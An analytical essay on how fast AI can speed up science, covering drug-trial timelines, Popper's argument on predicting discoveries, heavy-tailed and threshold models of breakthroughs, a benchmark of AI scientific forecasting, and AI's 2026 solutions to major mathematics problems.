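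The share of a project that AI can speed up matters more than how much faster AI makes that share. If AI does 95 percent of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes almost seven times as fast. If AI does only a third of it ten times as fast, the whole project goes just 1.4 times as fast. So although rapid progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can reason, it is weak evidence about how soon AI will produce new medicines, because AI can probably speed up a smaller share of that work.

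Digital fields have delays too. Mathematicians need to understand a proof before they can build on it, and a company may take years to adopt a new program. Some software research also needs long training runs on expensive chips. But none of these steps takes nearly as long as medical trials.

### A drug project in ten years

Steven Paul and colleagues, in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), estimated how long each step in drug development takes and how often projects pass it. The table adds a column in which AI searches for a molecule ten times as fast. This speedup is generous because chemists still have to make many of the molecules and test them in a laboratory.

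| Step | Usual years | Years with AI | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 0.45 | 51% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first good evidence that it works | 2.5 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III: large trial | 2.5 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 91% |
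| Whole project | 13.5 | 9.45 | 4% |

Making the search for a molecule ten times faster saves only about four years, because the search takes up a third of the original time. Making it instant would save less than six more months. Trials and review alone take eight years of a ten-year horizon. These figures are old and may be too low. Oettl estimates that clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

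Even on the shorter figures, a drug must enter human trials by the end of 2028 to reach patients by the end of 2036. To reach them by the end of 2034, when Acemoglu's window ends, it would have to enter trials by the end of 2026. Most new drugs that patients receive within that window will therefore come from molecules that researchers found before AI reached its present level.

Failures add further delay. About 12 of every 100 drugs that enter trials win approval, and phase II has the highest failure rate. Researchers who start a project today, even with fast AI design, would learn of a phase II failure after about five and a half years. Starting over would take another nine and a half years, so ten years is enough for only one full attempt.

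### Amodei's reply

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepted that experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit even very capable AI. He expected these limits to matter most at first and thought that intelligence would increasingly make it possible to get around them. He was describing AI that does a biologist's whole job, including directing laboratory work, not just data analysis. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI of this kind would take over a much larger share of research tasks.

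The reply is most convincing on better experiments. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because researchers must test drugs that barely work, and that better drugs would show their benefits sooner. Statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. If recruitment takes two years and follow-up takes six months, the trial could shrink from two and a half years to one. But researchers would still have to wait those six months, and the wait is much longer for diseases that develop slowly.

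Choosing better drug targets could also reduce failures. If AI doubled the success rate in phase II to 68 percent, about 23 of every 100 drugs entering trials would win approval instead of 12. That would be a major advance in medicine, even though the first of the extra drugs would still take as long to get through trials as drugs do now.

Running more research in parallel also increases the number of discoveries more than it speeds up any one of them. A thousand AI biologists can study a thousand diseases, but they can't make a one-year trial finish in a month. Companies could save time by starting phase III before phase II ends. But about two-thirds of drugs fail in phase II, so most of these large, expensive trials would expose patients to some risk to test drugs the companies would otherwise have dropped. AI also doesn't by itself supply more volunteers. Amodei acknowledged that some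 experiments must follow others, and gave this as a reason not to expect a hundredfold speedup.

The COVID-19 vaccines show that people can shorten trials when they have a strong reason. Amodei pointed out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in about nine months. Governments paid for manufacturing in advance, companies overlapped the trial stages, and the virus was so common that researchers quickly saw enough infections to compare the groups. A trial of a drug that slows dementia can also use advance funding and overlapping stages, but researchers would have to wait longer for results because dementia progresses slowly.

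Finally, Amodei replies that able researchers find ways around delays. They might replace some animal tests with lab-grown tissue, or use an early sign in the blood instead of waiting for a disease to develop. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts the real outcome, and mistakes can be deadly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, to help them live longer. A large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. Once researchers have validated an early sign, every later trial for the same disease can use it, so using early signs may save much more time in the second decade than in the first.

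Together, these improvements could change the ten-year result more than faster drug design would. Suppose they halved the eight years of trials and review. A project using AI design would then take about five and a half years, so one that began as late as mid-2031 could still reach patients by the end of 2036. If trials and review took as long as they do now, it would have to begin by mid-2027. Forecasters should therefore watch changes in trial length and failure rates more closely than how fast AI designs molecules.

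### Discovery and benefit

A forecast that AI will "cure" a disease within ten years can mean that scientists will discover a treatment by then or that patients will have it. If trials take as long as they do now, a treatment can reach patients nine years after its discovery. Even if AI doubled the number of good drug candidates found each year starting in 2027, patients might get almost no extra approved drugs before 2036.

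The delay can be longer outside medicine. Oettl cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that electric motors took 30 to 40 years to raise factory productivity. Owners at first installed the motors in factories designed around a central steam engine, and the large gains came when they built new factories with a separate motor for each machine.

Delays in using new ideas also reduce the estimates from the idea production function. In the earlier formula, doubling all research from 2026 raises TFP about 4 to 8 percent above its old path by 2036 if firms use new ideas immediately. If every idea takes eight years to come into use, as in the drug example, the gain by 2036 is only about 1 to 2 percent. With a two-year delay, which is more plausible for software, it is 3 to 7 percent. Even the smallest of these gains is slightly above Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but it requires all research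 to double at once in 2026.

Productivity statistics would also miss part of the benefit from medicine. Conversable Economist suggests that health improvements from AI research could matter more to people than the economic growth it produces.

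## Why the timing of breakthroughs is hard to forecast

Forecasters can estimate quite well how long a clinical trial will take because companies have run thousands of them. They have no such record for a particular breakthrough, which happens only once. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that no one can predict new knowledge even in principle.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for this view in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, by which he meant theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws of history and to foresee where they lead. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

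1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

The premise that knowledge shapes history is hard to dispute. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected the population to outgrow the food supply. He could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

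The argument depends mostly on the premise that future knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper found this convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that no society can either.

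Popper accepted that his conclusion about history follows only for events that depend on new knowledge. He ruled out forecasts of whole eras, but allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, such as the effect of a particular tax cut over the next year.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that by describing the wheel they have invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires the concept. Jules Verne could predict flying machines only because people already knew about birds and machines.

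Only one of the four kinds of revolutionary advance, a theory change, has to involve a concept of this sort. Solving a famous problem doesn't, because mathematicians have already stated the question. Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable, but his theorem allows a forecaster to be right more often than chance about a few statements, which would be useful. The theorem therefore doesn't support MacIntyre's attempt to extend his argument to mathematics, in which he inferred that no program could pick out even some of the statements that mathematicians would prove in the next ten years.

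### Predicting a discovery without knowing its content

The main reply to Popper is that we may be able to predict when discoveries will happen, how often they will happen or which questions they will answer, even if we can't predict their content. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which some people predicted at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. It also objects that if "future knowledge" means what people don't yet know, then it is unknown now by definition, and we can't infer from this how much of it there will be. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but argues that his reasoning itself depends on a weak form of historicism.

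Forecasting breakthroughs is similar to forecasting radioactive decay. Physicists cannot say when a single atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately how many in a large sample will do so in an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 open problems has a 10 percent chance of being solved in any year. A forecast date for any single problem would be almost useless, since the middle 80 percent of possibilities runs from one year to 22 years from now. But about 65 of the 100 problems should be solved within ten years, and the total will probably be between 56 and 74.

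That narrow range assumes that the problems are independent and that the yearly chance stays the same. A new AI system could raise the chance for all 100 at once, and the total would then be as hard to forecast as the system's arrival.

Popper anticipated part of this difficulty by distinguishing laws from trends. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Forecasters who extend past rates of discovery are relying on a trend, which lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and AI changes those conditions.

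Forecasts that extend past trends can be wrong by decades about when a breakthrough will come, as two examples in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) show. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions of the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that pace, the accuracy that AlphaFold reached in 2020 would have arrived in the 2070s. In weather simulation, an AI model ran 45,000 times as fast as the usual method, a speedup that faster computers alone would not have given until 2045.

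An analyst in 2015 could have said they were very unsure about these dates, but Generous and colleagues think a forecast of just a few years would have been hard to justify. They chose their examples because AI had done well in them, so the examples don't show how often such forecasts fail.

### Heavy tails

Even a correct count of future discoveries would leave their total value uncertain, because a few discoveries are worth far more than the rest. Economists often explain this by treating research as a search. In a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, each research attempt draws a technique at random, and an industry uses the best technique found so far. After 100 draws, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of beating the best technique, and after 10,000 draws the chance falls to 1 in 10,001. Improvements therefore become rarer unless research keeps growing, and the size of each improvement depends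 on how the techniques' values are distributed.

In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of "recombinant growth," new ideas are combinations of old ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so there are soon more pairs than researchers can test. Testing more pairs each year makes an early breakthrough more likely, but nobody knows how many they must test before they find a valuable one.

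Kortum found that a growing research effort produces steady growth in productivity if the best techniques follow a Pareto distribution. In this distribution, the chance that a discovery is worth more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible value. A lower exponent α (alpha) means a heavier tail. For any α above 1, the most valuable fraction *p* of discoveries holds this share of the total:

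share = p^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.2, the top 1 percent of discoveries account for about 46 percent of the total value (0.01^0.167). With α = 3, they account for about 5 percent. The table shows how this affects an average taken from past data when the least valuable discovery is worth 1.

| | α = 1.2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value held by the top 1% | 46% | 5% |
| True average value | 6 | 1.5 |
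| Expected average if the data include none of the top 1% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Data needed to halve the error in the average | About 64 times as much | 4 times as much |

A record of 100 past discoveries has a 37 percent chance of including none from the top 1 percent. If the tail exponent α is 3, such an omission hardly affects the estimated average. If α is 1.2, a forecaster using that record will probably estimate about half the true average and have no sign that anything is wrong. Another forecaster whose data happen to include one enormous discovery may greatly overestimate the average.

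Fitting the distribution instead of taking a simple average does not remove the problem. An exponent of 1.2 estimated from 100 discoveries has a standard error of about 0.12. Lowering the exponent by one standard error raises the average to 13.5, and raising it by one cuts the average to about 4.

If scientific progress per decade has a heavy tail, a forecast based on typical decades will be about right in most decades and much too low in a few. Judging forecasters by how often they come close therefore favours those who leave out breakthroughs, even if most of the long-run gain comes from the decades they got wrong.

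### Thresholds

Steady improvement can also produce a sudden result when a task succeeds only if every part is right. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps, and an AI system gets each step right with probability *r*. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct proof is *r*^50.

| Reliability per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

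If the error rate per step halved every year from 10 percent, the chance of completing a 50-step proof without error would rise from 0.5 percent to 53 percent in three years. Someone who watched only the finished proofs would see almost nothing but failures and then, soon afterwards, mostly successes, even though errors in the individual steps had been falling steadily.

To predict a date from the trend in error rates, a forecaster would also have to know how long the proof is, and for an unsolved problem nobody knows that until someone finds a proof. A 500-step proof needs an error rate ten times lower than a 50-step proof for the same chance of success. If the error rate halves every year, that takes another 3.3 years.

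The independence assumption matters a lot. At the other extreme, if one insight decided whether every step was right, the chance of success would equal the reliability of a single step and would rise gradually from 90 to 99.9 percent. Real proofs are probably somewhere between the two extremes, with many routine steps and a few hard ones on which most attempts fail.

The example also leaves out repeated attempts. When a computer can check proofs, a system with 90 percent reliability per step would have an even chance of producing at least one correct proof after about 134 independent attempts. The breakthrough could then come much earlier than the table shows, as soon as someone was willing to pay for the attempts. This approach needs fast, cheap checking, and it fails if every attempt misses the same idea.

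### Sudden jumps in past technology

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years early an advance came compared with the previous trend. Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

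The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the price of books. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century. Many of these came from trends so irregular that a jump meant little. Ten events caused a jump of at least a century that was also a clear break from the earlier trend. The table shows six of them.

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
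|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 years |
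| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

The other four were an Egyptian pyramid, a second telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and a German long-range gun from the First World War.

The trends AI Impacts studied had, on average, a 0.1 percent chance a year of a large, clear jump, or about 1 percent in ten years. At that rate, a forecaster following 100 independent trends would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one jump in a decade, but would have little idea which trend it would be in. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

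*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that these jumps made up only 1.4 percent of the data points but supplied about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends. A Pareto distribution would give the same shares with an exponent of about 1.85, which lies between the two cases in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over very different trends.

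Some of the jumps were foreseeable threshold effects. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to cross was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

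Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. Then experimenters found a ceramic that reached that limit in 1986 and another that passed 90 kelvin a year later. No trend in the older materials pointed to this jump. Nuclear weapons depended on fission, which scientists had discovered only a few years earlier.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure and on the trend line. The 1858 cable was so slow that a ship could deliver a message sooner if it was longer than about 1,400 words. Measured against an accelerating curve, which fits the earlier data on ship size better, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend. Some famous advances caused no jump. The group found that penicillin caused none in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. They also found no jump of even ten years in the two AI trends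 they studied, chess and image recognition.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a large jump should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old trend.

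### Whether AI can forecast science

AI models have read far more scientific papers than any person, so they might notice patterns that human forecasters miss. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this with a set of questions called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, taken mainly from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and from widely read AI papers. From these they made 17,429 questions of four kinds:

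- whether a described advance would happen by a certain date (yes or no)
- which of four methods would achieve it
- how the model itself would achieve it, in its own words
- in which month it would become public

They gave the questions to six models. The table shows the scores on results that appeared after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Yes or no | Choice of method | Own method (out of 10) | Median error in date |
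|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4 months late |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | – | – |

The models were good at recognising a promising method but no better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57 percent. When the models proposed their own methods, these were often workable but seldom matched what scientists later did.

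The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks. Wu and colleagues created the questions whose answer was "no" by altering details of real findings. In one pair, about whether a new type of opioid compound would strengthen pain relief in mice without certain side effects, GPT-5.4 rejected the true version and accepted the altered one. Getting such a pair right requires knowing how one experiment came out, a much narrower task than judging whether a field is close to a breakthrough. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50 percent on results published before its training data ended, where it had less need to forecast.

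The forecast dates were also late partly because every dated question concerned an advance that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances are each equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, and a forecaster sensibly picks the middle of that range for all of them. A test held after two years would include only the two or so that came early, and the forecasts for both would look years too late. Some of the lateness may still reflect a real bias. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6 percent, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83 percent. A model passed that score in May, earlier than any of the forecasts.

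People outperformed GPT-4o in a smaller comparison on 100 AI-related results. Given the same background material, they answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5 percent for the model, and 67 percent of the questions about methods, against 40 percent. But GPT-4o was one of the weakest of the six models and is now very old. The participants also answered after many of the results had appeared. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered others.

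In the experiment most useful to forecasters, Wu and colleagues used 500 of the results to compare models working from memory, models that could search material from before their cutoff, and models that could search everything. For results after its cutoff, searching the older material raised GPT-5.4's score for dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search, which could find the published result itself, added another 0.44. So most of the information the model lacked was not in the older material it found. Better forecasters might learn more from the same material, as the human participants seem to have done.

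### What better data could improve

Better data could help forecasters most with thresholds. AI developers could publish how reliably their models complete single steps of long tasks and how correlated the errors are, not just whether the whole task succeeded. Forecasters could then anticipate a jump, as they could have with the missile, though they would still have to guess the length of an unknown proof.

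Data would help less with heavy tails. Forecasters could estimate roughly how heavy the tail is from records of what past discoveries turned out to be worth, but with an exponent near 1.2, estimates of the average improve so slowly that another century of records might barely help. It is more honest to give a range and the chance of a very large outcome, as insurers do for earthquakes.

Even with perfect records, forecasters would face two limits. Nobody can describe a radically new concept before someone has thought of it, so a forecaster can at most estimate the probability that some theory change will happen in a field. And if a discovery depends partly on chance, its date stays uncertain even when the forecaster knows the exact odds, as with the problem that might take one year or 22.

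Forecasts can also change what they predict. McDonough notes that Marx, by publishing his theory, gave capitalists a chance to prevent the revolution he expected. In science, a forecast that AI will soon solve a problem may lead a company to fund the work that solves it.

Forecasters can still put dates and probabilities on questions that scientists have already stated, and then check how they did. Mathematics suits this best, because its open problems are public and a computer can check many of the answers. It is also the field where forecasters most clearly underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

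## Mathematics in 2026 compared with the forecasts

Several forecasts about AI and mathematics are easy to check because they concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's agents solved a second in September, and Levent Alpöge and Claude solved a third in November. Most forecasters had expected AI to solve its first in the 2030s.

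### What forecasters expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from experts in industry, universities and policy organisations. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecast of its 339 experts was 60 percent for 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For 2030 it was 20.4 percent. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions, gave almost the same figure.

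A solution counts for LEAP only once the Clay Institute accepts it, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. AI counts as having "substantially" assisted if five specialists would agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

The forecasting site Metaculus set a different test in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). It asks when an AI system working without a human partner will settle one of the prize problems, either by solving it or by showing that it is undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms cannot settle it. The "proof or disproof" must appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, but it doesn't need the Clay Institute's approval. In June 2026 the median answer was December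 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and they were very unsure, giving a 26.5 percent chance to a date before 2030.

Dan Mayland, one of LEAP's superforecasters, gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040, and explained his reasoning to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two-year wait almost ruled out 2027, whatever AI could do. The past record also looked discouraging, since the seven problems were about a century old on average and people had solved only one. A remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a prize problem raised his forecast most. Hassabis was about right on the date, but a rival company solved one first.

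Terence Tao was right about the general direction of AI in mathematics. In late 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, including a few high-profile ones. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records that 35 days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Tao said a proof needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date.

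### From the Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

AI's first successes came from a list of problems left by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom put the list online, hoping that modern techniques would solve the more obscure problems and leave the difficult ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people found that they had been solved years before. AI also helped at first by searching the literature for existing solutions. By February 2026, it had helped with around 100 of the problems and found original proofs for at least two, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026).

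The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was much more important. Erdős thought that, for points on a flat plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceeded his limit. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

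In July Alpöge and a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939. It concerns polynomial formulas, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture held that if such a formula passes a standard test for being reversible near every point, a formula of the same kind reverses it everywhere. Alpöge posted a formula that passes the test but has no such reverse. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many polynomials to check and that machines are good at checking them.

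OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said the computing cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) takes to mean per problem. He also notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved it in 88 hours. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Port writes that a few mathematicians coordinated the work but did not shape its content, and estimates that the computing and electricity cost $10 million or more.

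The agents solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have used his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution.

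### October's results and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. So it fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it was given, using computing worth very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

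One of these papers proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern how large the error in a simple formula for estimating the number of primes can become as the numbers grow. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

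The October proof limits the error in the estimated number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of *x*. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. For that count, the October limit allows an error of about 10^21, or 5 percent of the total, and the full hypothesis would allow about 10^12, less than a billionth. Before October, nobody had proved a limit of this form with any power below 1.

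Another October result is a method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is much of the work computers do in AI. Doubling the size of the tables multiplies the number of steps by 2^ω. OpenAI's model lowered the best known value of ω from about 2.37 to 2.25, so doubling the size takes about 4.8 times as many steps instead of 5.2. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

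Alpöge announced the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof also covers the generalised version, which extends the claim to a large family of similar functions. Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls the generalised version "vastly more important" in Hindustan Times. Many theorems in number theory had depended on its being true.

At about the same time, Claude solved a major problem in theoretical computer science. The determinant and the permanent are formulas that each turn a square table of numbers into a single number, and they differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short calculation exists for the permanent. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* describes the 70-page article in which Claude proved the conjecture.

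### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the whole wave of solutions. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to December, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

There were at most 31 solutions in 34 years, so a forecaster relying on that record would have expected about 0.9 a year, and fewer in six months. The actual rate was at least 70 times the old average. Chance can't explain a gap that large. A new system raised the odds for every problem at once, which a forecast that treats the problems as independent will miss.

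The ranking has weaknesses, but they don't come close to explaining a factor of 70. Counting mentions favours problems with famous names over ones that matter more to specialists. The ranking also depends on which years' papers it covers, because authors mention a problem less once someone has solved it. A ranking based on recent papers would leave out some older solutions and exaggerate the contrast. AI companies also chose famous problems deliberately, so the count is weaker evidence about the thousands of obscure questions that most mathematicians work on.

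The competing claim that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the top 500 problems is less reliable because language models ranked the problems, comparing them in pairs for importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) describes its list as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus.

Both the count and the October release are evidence against Blumberg's suspicion that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 percent.

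### Why checkable proofs suit AI

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician or an AI model states a theorem and derives it from the axioms and from Mathlib, a large library of earlier results. If any step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof.

Checking the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof took hours. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that two independent organisations, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement. Others have since cut it to 76,000 lines.

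Lean does not check whether the theorem stated at the top of the file is the one people care about. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website on which volunteers' AI agents sometimes produced valid proofs of mistranslated questions. The risk of proving the wrong statement is small for famous problems with short statements. The statement of the quasi-Riemann theorem is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function involved, so a person can check the wording.

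Automatic checking lets developers train a model by rewarding proofs that pass, and it also makes failure cheap. At $1,000 per attempt, the top of the range that Leech and colleagues give, OpenAI's 4,000 attempts in October would have cost about $11,000 for each of the 372 problems on which it reported a result, even though nine out of ten attempts failed. Failed attempts may have cost more than successful ones, since the model had no reason to stop early. A laboratory with the same success rate would have to run thousands of experiments to find out which ideas were wrong.

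Only some of the October papers had the protection of a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues put the share of problems with one at 42 percent, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported 127, about a third. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, all without Lean files, and repaired 14 others, which is a normal amount of error for new mathematics.

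### Old ideas and new ones

In mid-2026 the consensus was that AI had only applied known techniques. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing models, says so and adds that inventing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. A mathematician quoted there suggests asking whether a method is new or combines existing ones, whether it solves other problems, and whether it changes how people understand a field.

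By those standards, the October results were mostly syntheses, some of them very good. Keating says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Leech and colleagues describe its main contribution as a new sieve (a way of filtering whole numbers) that makes two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release already build on it.

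Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI's model used a favourite technique of his in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. The solutions also drew on a paper he had written with Sabine Braun and on Hannah Alpert's extension of that work. Many of the October papers joined distant parts of mathematics in this way, drawing on more knowledge than any one person has, according to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026).

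The Riemann proof is harder to classify as a new theory or an ingenious use of old ones. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from the October paper. The proof follows a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of transformations. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

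Even so, the proof undermines the usual reason for expecting a long wait. Many mathematicians believed that the Riemann hypothesis needed new theory and that AI could not supply it. At least one of those beliefs was wrong. If the proof contains no new theory, existing mathematics was much more powerful than the people who knew it best had thought.

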